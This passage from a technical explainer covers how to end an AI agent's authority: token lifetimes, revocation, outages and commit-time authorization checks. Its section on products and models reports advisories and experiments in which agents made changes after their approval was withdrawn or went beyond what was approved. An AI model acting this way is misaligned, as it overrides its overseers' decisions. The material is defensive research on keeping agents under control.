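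| A query for every call | 10,000 |

A renewal takes more work than a query, because the issuer has to authenticate the agent's software and sign a new token. But if 10,000 agents each made four calls a second, the rate in Deochake's test, checking every call would take 40,000 queries a second. Reusing each answer for ten seconds would cut this to about 1,000 a second. The same calculation applies to Gray and Cheriton's leases.

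Caching can hide how much traffic a service would face without it. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes an incident in its Sweden Central region on 29 September 2026. A planned deployment emptied an internal service's caches at a busy time of day, and two other defects made most lookups bypass the caches. Traffic to the service behind them rose to about 20 times its normal level, and customers of Azure OpenAI and Microsoft's agent service had errors for almost six hours. The lookups were for account settings, not revoked tokens, but an issuer that relies on cached answers could be overwhelmed in the same way.

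Pushed events need far less traffic. If the company withdraws each agent's authority once every 30 days on average, its 10,000 agents produce about one event every four minutes, and sending each event to 100 gateways takes 0.4 messages a second. If the issuer also sends every gateway a signed message every ten seconds, so that a gateway can tell when it has lost contact, that adds ten messages a second, which is almost all the traffic. Paying engineers to maintain the subscriptions, store the events and repair failed deliveries probably costs more than the traffic.

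### The cheapest lifetime

Shorter lifetimes mean more renewals but less exposure, so some lifetime gives the lowest total cost. The following model is a simple illustration and has no published source. Let c be the cost of one renewal, w the number of withdrawals per agent per minute, and h the harm per minute while withdrawn authority still works. Assume that authority ends only when it expires.

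An agent renews 1/T times a minute, which costs c/T. Each withdrawal leaves a mean exposure gap of T/2, so exposure costs whT/2 a minute. The total is

C(T) = c/T + whT/2

The derivative, −c/T² + wh/2, is zero at

T = √(2c/(wh))

At that lifetime the company spends as much on renewals as it loses through exposure. The table assumes one withdrawal per agent in 30 days (43,200 minutes) and harm of one dollar a minute.

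| Cost of a renewal | Cheapest lifetime | Total cost per agent in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 cent (automatic) | 56 seconds | $0.93 |
| 1 cent (a language model reviews the request) | 29 minutes | $29 |
| $1 (a person approves) | 4.9 hours | $294 |

These inputs are illustrative, and a company would need to substitute its own. An error in an input changes the cheapest lifetime by a smaller proportion, because that lifetime depends on the square root of each input. If a renewal costs 100,000 times as much, the cheapest lifetime is only 316 times as long. Choosing a lifetime twice or half as long as the cheapest one raises the total cost by 25%.

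The assumption that harm grows in proportion to time is a more serious problem. It roughly fits a thief who copies records at a steady rate, but it doesn't fit the PocketOS incident, where a single call did nearly all the damage.

The formula also leaves out the value of a person's judgement. A person reviewing a renewal may notice a problem that nobody has reported, and so end authority that no one had yet decided to withdraw. That is the reason to pay for human approval, which on these numbers costs far more than the thousandth of a cent for renewal by software. A company can use both, with tokens that software renews every minute and a grant that a person reviews every few hours.

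### When revocation is worth adding

By the earlier formula, (T − L)²/(2T), a revocation that takes five minutes to arrive saves 142 minutes of exposure per withdrawal with the 4.9-hour token lifetime that suits human approval, 25 minutes with an hour-long token, and 1.25 minutes with a ten-minute one. It saves nothing with the 56-second lifetime, because the token always expires before the revocation arrives.

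The company could save the same 25 minutes by cutting the lifetime from an hour to ten minutes, which reduces the mean gap from 30 minutes to five. Each agent then needs 3,600 more renewals in 30 days, which cost 3.6 cents in total. For 10,000 agents, that is $360 a month, which wouldn't pay for one engineer to look after a revocation system. If renewals are automatic and the issuer is reliable, shortening the lifetime should come first. Revocation is worth much more if renewals are expensive or the company needs long lifetimes for another reason.

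A company that has revocation can use longer lifetimes, but only up to a point. Suppose a proportion q of revocations never arrive. If L is short compared with T, the lifetime affects exposure only in those cases, and the cheapest lifetime becomes √(2c/(qwh)). If one revocation in twenty fails, the cheapest lifetime is 22 hours, about 4.5 times the 4.9 hours without revocation.

### Lifetimes during an outage

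The term c does not yet include the working time lost when the issuer is down. An agent whose token expires during an outage has to stop, even though nobody has withdrawn its authority. Suppose agents renew only at expiry, and an outage of length O begins at a random moment. If O is shorter than the token lifetime T, a share O/T of the agents stop, and the mean time lost per agent is O²/(2T). If O is longer than T, every agent stops, and the mean time lost is O − T/2.

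| Lifetime | Agents that stop in a 30-minute outage | Mean loss, 30-minute outage | Mean loss, six-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% | 29.5 minutes | 6.0 hours |
| 10 minutes | 100% | 25 minutes | 5.9 hours |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 7.5 minutes | 5.5 hours |
| 24 hours | 2% | 0.3 minutes | 45 minutes |

Tokens that last an hour or less give little protection against a long outage. In a short outage, an hour-long token is more useful than a ten-minute one, and early renewal can also help. If an agent renews its hour-long token after 30 minutes, it always has at least 30 minutes left, so a 30-minute outage doesn't interrupt its work. However, the issuer then handles twice as many renewals, and the agent keeps its access for an average of 45 minutes after a withdrawal instead of 30, because its current token always has between 30 and 60 minutes left.

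### Failing open and failing closed

A lost revocation leaves the agent with authority it should no longer have, the opposite of a failed renewal's effect. An enforcement point that queries the issuer about every request can fail either way. Its designers have to choose whether it accepts requests when it can't get an answer (failing open) or refuses them (failing closed).

Suppose the company's enforcement points lose contact with the issuer for 30 minutes. If the company withdraws each agent's authority once every 30 days on average, it will want to stop about seven of its 10,000 agents during the outage. If the enforcement points fail closed, they stop those seven and the other 9,993. If they fail open, all 10,000 continue. Unless they keep a list of revoked tokens, they also accept tokens that the company revoked before the outage but that have not yet expired. At any moment, about seven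 tokens are in that state if tokens last an hour, and about 194 if they last 28 hours.

Failing open seems better on these numbers if outages and withdrawals are unrelated, but a thief who can cut the connection between the deployment service and the issuer can make a revoked token work again. The choice should also depend on the action, since a half-hour delay in releasing a repair is usually tolerable and a malicious release may not be. The deployment service could refuse releases when it gets no answer from the issuer, while the log service keeps accepting read requests.

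A grace period is a limited form of failing open. The enforcement point accepts an expired token for, say, another 20 minutes if it has confirmed for itself, without relying on the agent, that the issuer is unreachable. Microsoft Entra ID's backup service applies this idea on a large scale. According to Virtualization Review (2026), sessions from the last three days should continue to work during an outage, but administrators can't create accounts or change group membership. An administrator therefore can't remove someone from the deployment group until the main service returns.

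### Outages at Microsoft, Amazon and Google

On 22 December 2025 Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, its just-in-time access service, had errors for more than ten hours because a change to its database configuration made it run out of connections under heavy load. Microsoft says some customers couldn't activate roles, approve requests or end a role early, although retrying sometimes worked. Roles due to expire still ended on time. If the web shop's engineer had tried to withdraw a colleague's deployment role that morning, the request might have failed, but the role would still have expired on schedule. An engineer with no active role might have been unable to get one.

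The next failure mainly affected programs. Managed identities let programs in Microsoft's cloud obtain tokens without storing a password. On 3 February 2026, customers in two US regions had trouble obtaining those tokens for almost six hours, according to Microsoft. The trouble began as the company was recovering from another fault:

1. Microsoft restored access to some storage that new virtual machines need, and many blocked jobs resumed at once.
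2. Their requests overloaded the managed identity service in the East US region.
3. Programs that received errors automatically tried again, which increased the load.
4. The system redirected retries to West US and overloaded the service there too.
5. Engineers added capacity twice, but the retries used it up.
6. They removed all traffic so that the service could recover, then let requests back in gradually.

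The affected services included Copilot Studio, a product for building agents. Microsoft says its customers could have done nothing to avoid the incident.

Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 shows how leases can prolong a failure. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to an address record that one of its programs had emptied by mistake. The program had checked that its plan was the newest, was delayed, and then acted on the outdated check, much like the paused lease holder Kleppmann described. The fault cut off DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend.

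The system that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a lease on each one and checks in with it every few minutes. These checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out while it was down. Virtual machines that were already running continued to work, but customers couldn't start new ones. DynamoDB was working again by 2:25 in the morning. The management system then tried to renew so many leases at once that each attempt timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and had restored every lease by 5:28, three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

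The closest example of an outage caused by expiring credentials is a smaller part of the same incident. In Redshift, Amazon's data analysis service, some machines couldn't refresh their expired credentials. Redshift automatically tried to replace those machines, but Amazon couldn't start new ones at the time. The attempted replacement made the outage last longer than expiry alone would have, and some customers' systems stayed unavailable until 4:05 the following morning, more than a day after DynamoDB had recovered.

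In June 2025, an outage affected Google's Service Control, which checks API requests against customers' policies. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, when Google restarted the service, many copies of it contacted the same database at once, and the resulting overload took up to another two hours and 40 minutes to fix. In its own report, reproduced by its customer Ventrata, Google promises to make the service fail open, letting requests through when the checks fail. Google evidently decided that refusing legitimate requests had done more harm than missing some checks would have. A company that uses such checks to stop misbehaving agents might decide differently.

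A shared expiry time can produce a similar surge. On 30 September 2026, a temporary hold on updates to Microsoft's network gateways expired, and many updates resumed within a short period. The restarting gateways all requested their settings, and the overloaded control service couldn't supply them. After about 30 minutes, some gateways returned to their last working settings, which restored their connections. The expired hold wasn't a credential, but 10,000 agents that all start at 09:00 with hour-long tokens would cause the same problem at 10:00, when the issuer would get 10,000 requests at once instead of 2.8 a second.

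Agents can avoid this by staggering their renewals. If each agent renews at a random moment between 50% and 80% of its token's lifetime, the renewals spread over 18 minutes, at about nine a second. Staggering doesn't help after an outage, when all the agents are overdue. If each of them retries once a second, the issuer receives 10,000 requests a second while it is restarting. The usual remedy is randomised exponential backoff, in which a program waits about one second after the first failure, two after the second, four after the third and so on, with random variation each time. Google said that Service Control had lacked this.

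### Vault's leases and revocation jobs

HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores and hands out secrets, combines leases with revocation. It can create a password for each agent on request, as HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* explains, and every such secret must have a lease. In the web shop this could work as follows:

1. The agent requests access to the shop's database.
2. Vault creates a database account and returns its password, together with a lease of one hour.
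3. The agent's software renews the lease before the hour is up, if Vault allows it.
4. When the lease ends, Vault connects to the database and withdraws the account. An engineer can start the same job at 14:07.

An engineer can also revoke a group of leases, such as all passwords for a certain database, with a single command. Revoking the token an agent uses to log in to Vault revokes all the leases created with that token. The agent's software can also manage its own leases. The Vault library for Spring, a Java framework, renews leases just before they end and revokes them when the program shuts down.

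Vault's database leases expire differently from signed tokens. A deployment service rejects an expired token by checking its own clock, but a database may have no record of Vault's lease, so Vault has to disable the account when the lease ends. Expiry in Vault is therefore a scheduled revocation and can fail in the same ways as any other revocation.

HashiCorp's *Troubleshoot irrevocable leases* demonstrates this failure with a PostgreSQL database. The tutorial has the reader create a password with a short lease and then switch off the database. When the lease ends, Vault can't connect to the database. It tries six times, with growing pauses, then marks the lease as irrevocable and stops trying. An ordinary request to revoke the lease also fails. The reader then forces the revocation, and Vault reports success even though the database is still off. The list of irrevocable leases is now empty,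 but the account is still in the database. In real use, the password could still work when the database comes back, unless the database has its own expiry date for it. HashiCorp warns that forced removal can leave Vault's records inconsistent with the systems it manages.

Vault also has to store every lease until it ends, so the number stored is the rate at which programs create leases times how long each lasts. Vault's default and maximum token lifetimes are both 32 days, according to HashiCorp's *Getting warning lease count exceeds warning lease threshold in Vault Operational Logs*. A faulty agent that logs in again every minute, instead of reusing its token, would build up 46,080 leases in that time. With one-hour lifetimes, it would never have more than about 60.

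HashiCorp calls an extreme build-up of leases a lease explosion, and its *Revoking Vault leases in bulk* says one can exceed millions of leases. The leases take up memory on the active server, and the problem can spread until the whole group of servers stops responding. HashiCorp's *Prevent lease explosions* therefore recommends the shortest default lifetime possible. Shorter lifetimes reduce load here, instead of increasing it as they usually do, because an abandoned lease uses Vault's resources until it expires. Shortening the default during an incident brings no immediate relief, since existing leases keep their old lifetimes.

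Restarting Vault can also be slow, because it first loads all its leases into memory. One operator reported in a HashiCorp forum discussion, *Huge number of leases while using /auth/kubernetes*, that this took 90 to 120 minutes for each copy of the server. That is only one installation, but a delay of that length would be long enough to stop every agent with an hour-long lease.

A company can limit the number of leases in Vault, and new installations since version 1.16 have a limit by default. HashiCorp's *Troubleshoot lease problems* shows that Vault refuses new logins once it reaches the limit. One faulty agent could therefore use up a shared limit and lock out other agents, so each group of agents should have its own limit.

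Very short leases create a lot of work if agents request a new password every time instead of renewing. With 10,000 agents and ten-minute leases, Vault would create and revoke about 17 database accounts a second. HashiCorp's *Expiration Manager* gives a default of 200 revocation workers. If each handles one lease at a time, they keep up only if a revocation takes less than 12 seconds on average. When many leases end together, the limit on workers protects Vault's storage, but some passwords keep working after their leases end because their revocations are still queued.

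A fault in Vault's own timekeeping could have the same result. HashiCorp's *Vault Renewed Nearly-Expired Leases With Incorrect Non-Expiring TTLs* (2021) disclosed that a lease renewed just before its final limit could become permanent. The corrected version refuses renewals in the last second and revokes any permanent leases it finds. Until a company installed it, someone would have noticed the permanent leases only by checking the list of leases.

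### Ten mechanisms in a simulation

Liu and colleagues, whose experiments showed that gateways can miss a revocation that their receiver has stored, also compared ten ways of ending authority in a simulation of 1,000 gateways, repeated with 30 random seeds. In the main test, they blocked the operator's usual delivery path to 20% of the gateways. To pass, a mechanism had to stay within limits on stale calls (calls accepted after the revocation), lost availability, messages and data. Every gateway also had to receive an explicit revocation and produce evidence of it that others could check.

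| Mechanism | Result with 20% of gateways blocked |
|---|---|
| Push, plus repair by other gateways and a readable log | Passed |
| Polling a signed log (two versions) | Passed |
| Push with retries | Failed: reached only 80% of gateways |
| Stream of CAEP events | Failed: reached only 80% of gateways |
| Downloaded status list | Failed: reached 80%, with 750,000 bytes per gateway |
| Heartbeats | Failed: 12 messages per gateway, no explicit revocation |
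| Expiry after 60 seconds | Failed: no explicit revocation |
| Query for every call, failing open | Failed: 600 messages per gateway |
| Query for every call, failing closed | Failed: 600 messages, 20% of availability lost |

Expiry and heartbeats failed partly because the researchers required an explicit "revoked" message. Neither method sends one, since both end the agent's authority by withholding a renewal. A company that needs proof for an auditor may have the same requirement, but for one that only wants the agent to stop, the result is weak evidence against expiry.

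The two passing methods differed greatly in how many calls got through:

| | Stale calls per gateway | Messages per gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Push with repair, 20% blocked | 0.877 | 8.001 |
| Log polling, 20% blocked | 50.549 | 6.001 |
| Push with repair, 50% blocked | 1.663 | 9.501 |
| Log polling, 50% blocked | 50.549 | 6.001 |

With 20% of gateways blocked, repair reduced stale calls by 98% for two more messages per gateway. With 50% blocked, it exceeded the researchers' preset limit of 8.1 messages, so they reported it as a failure. Keeping to a preset limit is good practice, but this one was barely above what repair used in the easier test. An engineer would probably accept three and a half more messages per gateway than polling uses if that prevented 49 stale calls.

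The number of stale calls under polling depends heavily on the interval. Gateways polled every ten seconds, so a revocation took about five seconds on average to reach them, and 50 stale calls would be consistent with a rate of ten calls a second. Polling every second should reduce the stale calls to about five but would require ten times as many messages.

All ten mechanisms are simplified models, not the products or standards they resemble. The simulation also assumes that the repair path keeps working when the usual path fails. If both paths ran over the same broken network, repair would deliver nothing, and polling might also deliver nothing.

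### Counting refused renewals

A company could decide much of this by sorting the refused renewals in its own records by cause. With hour-long tokens, 10,000 agents make 7.2 million renewals in 30 days. If each agent has its authority withdrawn once in that time, 10,000 renewals, or one in 720, should be refused. If outages make more than 0.14% of renewals fail permanently, expiry causes more accidental interruptions than intended ones. With one-minute tokens, the threshold is 0.0023%, and an agent has much less time to retry. The reviews of Microsoft's outages report how long the outages lasted but not how many renewals failed.

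The corresponding figure for revocation is the share of withdrawals that at least one enforcement point has not applied by the time the token expires. The company also needs to know how often both methods fail together, because an identity service that can't renew tokens may be unable to revoke them either. The hardest input to estimate may be the harm from interrupting an honest agent, which could be a few minutes' delay or a database left half converted.

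## Work already under way when authority ends

An agent that loses its authority halfway through a job can leave a database half converted or leave work running without it. Expiry and revocation both make an enforcement point refuse the agent's next request, but neither cancels a request already accepted.

Suppose the web shop's agent holds a token that covers deployments, the company's job queue and its cloud account:

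1. At 14:10 the agent queues a price update to run at 15:00. The queue checks the token and accepts the job.
2. At 14:15 the agent has the cloud provider hold ten extra servers until 16:00. The provider checks the token and returns a reservation number.
3. At 14:20 the agent obtains another token, valid until 15:20, and passes it to a second agent that will run tests.
4. At 14:25 the agent emails a sales report to a contractor.
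5. At 14:29 the agent sends a deployment that takes five minutes. The deployment service checks the token and begins.
6. At 14:30 the agent's own token expires.

| What continues | Why the expiry doesn't stop it |
|---|---|
| The deployment, until 14:34 | The service checked the token at the start and doesn't check again |
| The price update at 15:00 | The queue checked the token at 14:10, and the program that runs the job has its own credential |
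| The second agent, until 15:20 | Its token has its own signature and expiry |
| The server reservation, until 16:00 | The provider asks only for the reservation number |
| The contractor's copy of the report | Nobody needs the agent's token to read a delivered email |

If the engineer had revoked the token just before 14:30, the issuer might also have cancelled the second agent's token, provided it had recorded where that token came from. The other four rows would be the same.

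Zhou and Zhang point out that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. After a timeout, that may be unknown. Revoking the grant then prevents a retry, but somebody still has to check the deployment service to find out what happened to the original request.

The engineer may also have wanted some of the remaining work done. A grant that lasts until 14:30 could require the agent to start its work by then or to finish it by then, and the token's expiry doesn't show which. If a company uses five-minute tokens only to limit theft, cancelling every queued job when its token expires would disrupt ordinary work. At 15:00 the queue needs to check whether the grant still covers the price update, and it can't determine that from the old token.

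### Checking when the change becomes permanent

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a rule for this later check, which he calls commit-time authorization. The service that makes a change permanent must confirm, in the same indivisible step, that one complete and current justification covers that exact change. A justification can have five parts:

- **Grant:** an approval that is still in force and names the exact change.
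- **Premises:** the facts that the approval relied on, such as the version of a file, which must still be true.
- **Dependencies:** earlier steps that must have finished.
- **Binding:** a match between the approved change and the request, including its target, operation and content.
- **Eligibility:** permission to use this route, which ends if, for example, somebody cancels the branch of work that the request came from.

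Every policy must require the grant and the binding. The other parts apply only where the policy calls for them.

The system has to check the approval and make the change in one step. Otherwise the approval could end between the two, just as a lease can end while its holder is paused. A database can prevent this by locking the records during the check or by making the update conditional on the approval. When Santos-Grueiro revoked approvals after a separate check but before the write, the unauthorised write went through every time.

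### Two approvals for ticket 42

Each part of a justification can be genuine and current without anyone having approved the change. Santos-Grueiro's example concerns an agent that wants to change the status of support ticket 42:

1. Somebody grants approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7.
2. The ticket advances to version 8.
3. Somebody grants approval 4 for version 8, and later revokes it.
4. Approval 3 remains in force. The agent now requests the change.

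A service that checks each part separately finds a live grant from approval 3 and a true statement from approval 4 that the ticket is at version 8. It accepts the change, although approval 3 was for an older version and approval 4 no longer exists. Version 8 might contain a customer's message that the fault has returned, in which case the only approver who considered that message has withdrawn.

The faulty check lets different justifications supply different parts, whereas commit-time authorization requires a single justification to supply every part. Each signed statement therefore includes the identifier of its justification, and the service won't combine statements with different identifiers. Santos-Grueiro's machine-checked proofs show that an accepted change has a live approval given for the current version, provided that issuers never reuse an identifier and honestly record the version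 for which they gave each approval.

The rule doesn't require every approval to be current. If approval 4 were still in force, the service would accept the change because of it and ignore the outdated approval 3.

### A reservation that works once

The ticket service can check an approval and change a ticket in one step only if it controls both records. If a separate service keeps the approvals, the ticket service can't lock them while it writes. Santos-Grueiro's solution is for the approval service to hand over a small piece of authority in advance:

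1. The approval service checks the justification.
2. It issues a reservation for this exact change to version 7 of the ticket, with an expiry time and a random number that it never uses again.
3. The ticket service checks the reservation and the ticket's version. In the same transaction, it changes the ticket and records the random number as used.
4. If the agent presents the reservation again, the ticket service refuses it.

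The reservation is a lease, so it stays valid until it expires even if the approval behind it is revoked. In one scripted test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, with expiry at tick 12. The approval was revoked at tick 11, but the reservation still worked until the end of tick 12. If a reservation lasts τ and each clock is accurate to within ε, the change can happen up to τ + 2ε after issue. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 1.002 seconds. This exposure gap is much shorter than with an hour-long token, and it permits only one known change.

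A rival system, CONTINUITY, makes a different compromise. In Santos-Grueiro's comparison, it rejected a permit whose approval had ended during the permit's lifetime, while his own reservation would allow such a permit. But it accepted a permit for version 7 of the ticket after the ticket had reached version 8.

Both halves of the reservation have a long history. *Recent-secure authentication* (Stubblebine, 1995) proposed enforcing revocation in distributed systems by requiring recent evidence. A related patent, *Specifying security protocols and policy constraints in distributed systems*, tests whether |t_now − t_stamp| ≤ δ, where t_stamp is the timestamp on a statement of validity and δ is the maximum age the policy allows. Rivest's later argument about certificates follows the same principle. A service that owns both the approval and the ticket can make δ zero, while a reservation makes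 it up to τ + 2ε.

The idea of single-use authority comes from work on credentials that are used up. *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, which Bowers, Bauer and colleagues presented in February 2007, considers authority to open a door once or to use something limited, such as a concert ticket. They also designed protection against losing a credential without gaining anything when a system fails or somebody misbehaves. Santos-Grueiro's transaction addresses part of the same problem, because the ticket service uses up the reservation only if it also makes the change, but a reservation can still expire before anyone uses it.

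### Evidence from products and models

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories, all since fixed, for three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the agent did. For example, Cursor showed the user a command without its arguments, and Claude Code installed a plugin from a branch with the same name as the approved version. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts changed, such as when somebody rewrote a script the user had already approved.

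These cases show that real products need the binding and premise checks, but they are much weaker evidence about authority that has ended, because only one of the 17 closely resembles the 15:00 price update. In that case, OpenClaw ran a queued action after its policy had become stricter. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw. None of the 17 involves a mixture of two approvals, which Santos-Grueiro tested only in cases he constructed.

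He also tested whether agents stop by themselves when authority changes. Five models worked on 18 tasks, with instructions that permitted a change only while its approval and conditions still held. During each task, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The agent received no signal, a notice, or a tool to look up the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change that no service stopped.

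| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused the rest under a cybersecurity policy. Agents in the first column had no signal and so no way to discover a withdrawn approval, which means that column doesn't measure disobedience. Their ordinary tools could reveal some of the other changes, but the models usually missed those too. A status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but it helped the other models much less.

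A notice is therefore worth sending, at least to the stronger models. It can't replace the check, because an approval may end after the agent has read its last message. In tests of LangChain, a common framework for building agents, LangChain paused for a person's approval and then ran the action without calling the model again. All 28 writes whose authority ended during the pause went through. In matching tests, the added check blocked all 28.

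The test closest to the web shop used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The agent had to fix an old bug in Requests, a Python library, and publish the result to production. After the agent had read its approval, Santos-Grueiro revoked it without notice. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 each did two tasks twice, for 12 runs. The release service published all 12 changes despite the revocations when it checked only the state of the code repository, but none when it also checked the approval in the same transaction. All 12 published changes had passed their software tests.

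The zero follows from the design. The more useful findings are that the protected service accepted all 12 changes whose approval was still in force, and that refusal didn't leave the agents stuck. In 11 of the 12 revoked runs, the agent published to a staging system instead, an alternative that was described in the release instructions and for which it had separate approval. In the other run, it stopped. The two smaller models rarely got as far as publishing anything, so their runs provide little evidence.

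Santos-Grueiro's checking program, CommitGate, took an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer to check approval than a simpler program that makes the same decision and uses the same reservations. The whole procedure, including the reservation and the write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds. A company that currently makes no such check would therefore add more than half a millisecond, but even 57 milliseconds is negligible for a deployment.

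When 16 workers held reservations for the same version of a ticket, the first write changed the version and the service refused the other 15. An agent can also invalidate its own approval. All five models sent LangChain two writes together, both approved for version 7, and the first made the second out of date. A premise that named only the fields that matter to the approver would avoid some of these refusals.

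### Finding out whether anything is left

Commit-time authorization decides about a single change when it arrives. At 14:31 the engineer may want to know whether any more changes can arrive under the old grant. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a procedure for answering this. They start with the root grant, from which the agent, its helpers and its queued jobs all derive their authority:

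1. The issuer cuts the root grant. In the same step, it fixes a list of the services that work under the grant could reach, and a list of messages already sent between them. Nobody can obtain new authority from the grant after this.
2. Each provider on the list, such as the job queue or the cloud company, installs a barrier. From then on, it refuses any change that depends on the old grant.
3. A provider may have accepted changes before its barrier was in place, some of them after the cut. It issues a receipt for each.
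4. Each provider reports what has happened to every remaining item of work.
5. A verifier matches every message on the list with exactly one outcome: a listed service accepted it, a barrier stopped it, or it expired.

The last step is necessary because two accurate reports can still miss a job in transit. The company's scheduler may report that it has nothing to send, and then send a job. The queue may report that it is empty just before the job arrives, and the job will still run.

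The verifier returns "quiescent" if nothing can take effect under the old grant any more, "not quiescent" if it has evidence that something still can, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. In the web shop, it returns "not quiescent" at 14:31 because the price update is still in the queue. Suppose the queue then removes the job, and the second agent and the deployment service both report, but the cloud company doesn't respond to questions about the reserved servers. The verifier then returns "indeterminate", however long the engineer waits, because it never treats a missing reply as success.

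A "quiescent" verdict covers work that had already passed through the gateways, where the stages of revocation delivery end. It doesn't mean that the 14:29 deployment has been undone or that every agent has stopped.

### A worker with two employers

An engineer could avoid much of this by deleting everything downstream of the cancelled grant, but that can also stop work that is still authorized. Suppose the second agent runs tests for the web shop and, under a separate grant, for a colleague's project. Deleting the agent stops the colleague's work too. If the engineer leaves the agent running, it may finish the cancelled web shop work and appear to have the colleague's permission for it.

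Zhu and Wang require an explicit transfer. Work may continue only if the colleague's grant is current and is sufficient by itself to authorize it. The system then records that grant as the new basis, without changing or widening the work. If the work needed both grants from the start, it must end when either is cut.

The question of who keeps authority has a neat mathematical answer when any one grant is enough. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, draw each delegation as an arrow in a graph G that starts from a trusted root. Removing the arrow e should end the authority of

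reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

meaning the agents that the root could reach before the removal and can't reach afterwards. Suppose agents A and B both delegate to C, which delegates to D. If A withdraws its delegation, C and D can still rely on B, so nobody should lose authority. Deleting everything downstream would wrongly stop both. The opposite error occurs if D belongs to another company and C's only authority came from A. A deletion confined to the first company then stops C but misses D.

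Two simultaneous withdrawals can also end authority that neither would end alone. If A and B withdraw their grants to C at the same moment and the system checks each request against the original graph, it finds both times that C has another source of authority. C then keeps working with no authority at all. The system has to remove both grants from the graph before it checks who still has authority.

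In a replay of workflows built with LangGraph, another agent framework, the formula preserved a shared agent's authority in all 320 cases where the agent had another valid source for it. Deleting everything downstream would have revoked that authority. The runs came from only 25 combinations of workflow and input, each repeated 20 times, so the count is weak evidence of how common shared agents are, though 13 of the combinations contained one.

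### Seventeen cases on a local ledger

Zhu and Wang tested their procedure with 17 scripted cases. In the main comparison, a worker program had already scheduled a change when the controller tried to stop it. The worker acknowledged the cancellation but submitted the change anyway.

| Action taken | Late change |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | Accepted in 2 of 2 cases |
| Root grant cut, no barrier | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
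| Root grant cut and barrier installed | Refused in 2 of 2 |

The barrier also worked after a restart and against a program that had loaded its data before the cut. All 17 cases ended as expected. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected 44 altered records, even though the researchers had recalculated the digital fingerprints to match.

The tests are narrow. They ran against a local ledger with no outside provider, the "changes" were harmless entries in a record, and the researchers chose the cases and the expected outcomes. The results are good evidence that the program follows its own rules and that a cut without barriers isn't enough, but they can't show whether a real queue or cloud company would supply the reports a verdict depends on.

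### What these methods demand

Every important change has to pass through a service that cooperates. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee doesn't cover changes that take another route or facts that the policy's author forgot to include. At PocketOS, Railway would have had to ask for approval of that particular deletion. If an outside provider can't list its pending work or install a barrier, Zhu and Wang's verdict stays "indeterminate", because nobody outside the provider can tell whether a late change is still coming. A company can put its own gateway in front of the provider, but the gateway can only refuse new requests. For outside services, where the engineer has least control, the procedure will often only identify which supplier somebody needs to call.

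The check also makes the system depend on live services again, which self-contained tokens were designed to avoid. If the approval service is down, protected changes can go ahead only under reservations it has already issued. Santos-Grueiro did not test such outages. An earlier paper, *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates*, by Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning, found no significant overhead in practice when a file system consulted a database of revocations and already-used certificates during file access. As with failing closed, the dependence is easiest to justify for rare and serious actions such as releases.

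A correct refusal can still do damage. Suppose an agent is converting five database tables and the engineer withdraws approval after the third. The database refuses the last two changes, leaving the company with tables in two formats. Commit-time authorization doesn't guarantee that a job will finish or recover, and Zhu and Wang treat undoing a change as a separate task with its own authorization. The company can put all five changes into one transaction, or give someone else authority beforehand to restore the old tables.

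None of this recovers information. The contractor keeps the sales report, and whatever an agent has already read may still be in its context or in a file it saved. The company can check an email before it goes out and restrict what the agent does with stored data, but it has to do these separately from ending the agent's access to the original records.

A job queue with long delays would be a good place to try commit-time authorization. Engineers could revoke test grants at random moments between when a job is queued and when it runs, including while a reservation is open, a case Santos-Grueiro tested only on a simulated clock. They would count the changes made after revocation, the legitimate jobs refused and the jobs left half done, then repeat the test with the approval service switched off.

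Testing root-scoped quiescence needs a workflow that crosses company boundaries and includes at least one shared agent. The operators could request a verdict after every finished task and record how many verdicts were still "indeterminate" an hour later. They should also keep watching the systems after each "quiescent" verdict, since a late change would mean that the list of services was incomplete or a barrier had failed.
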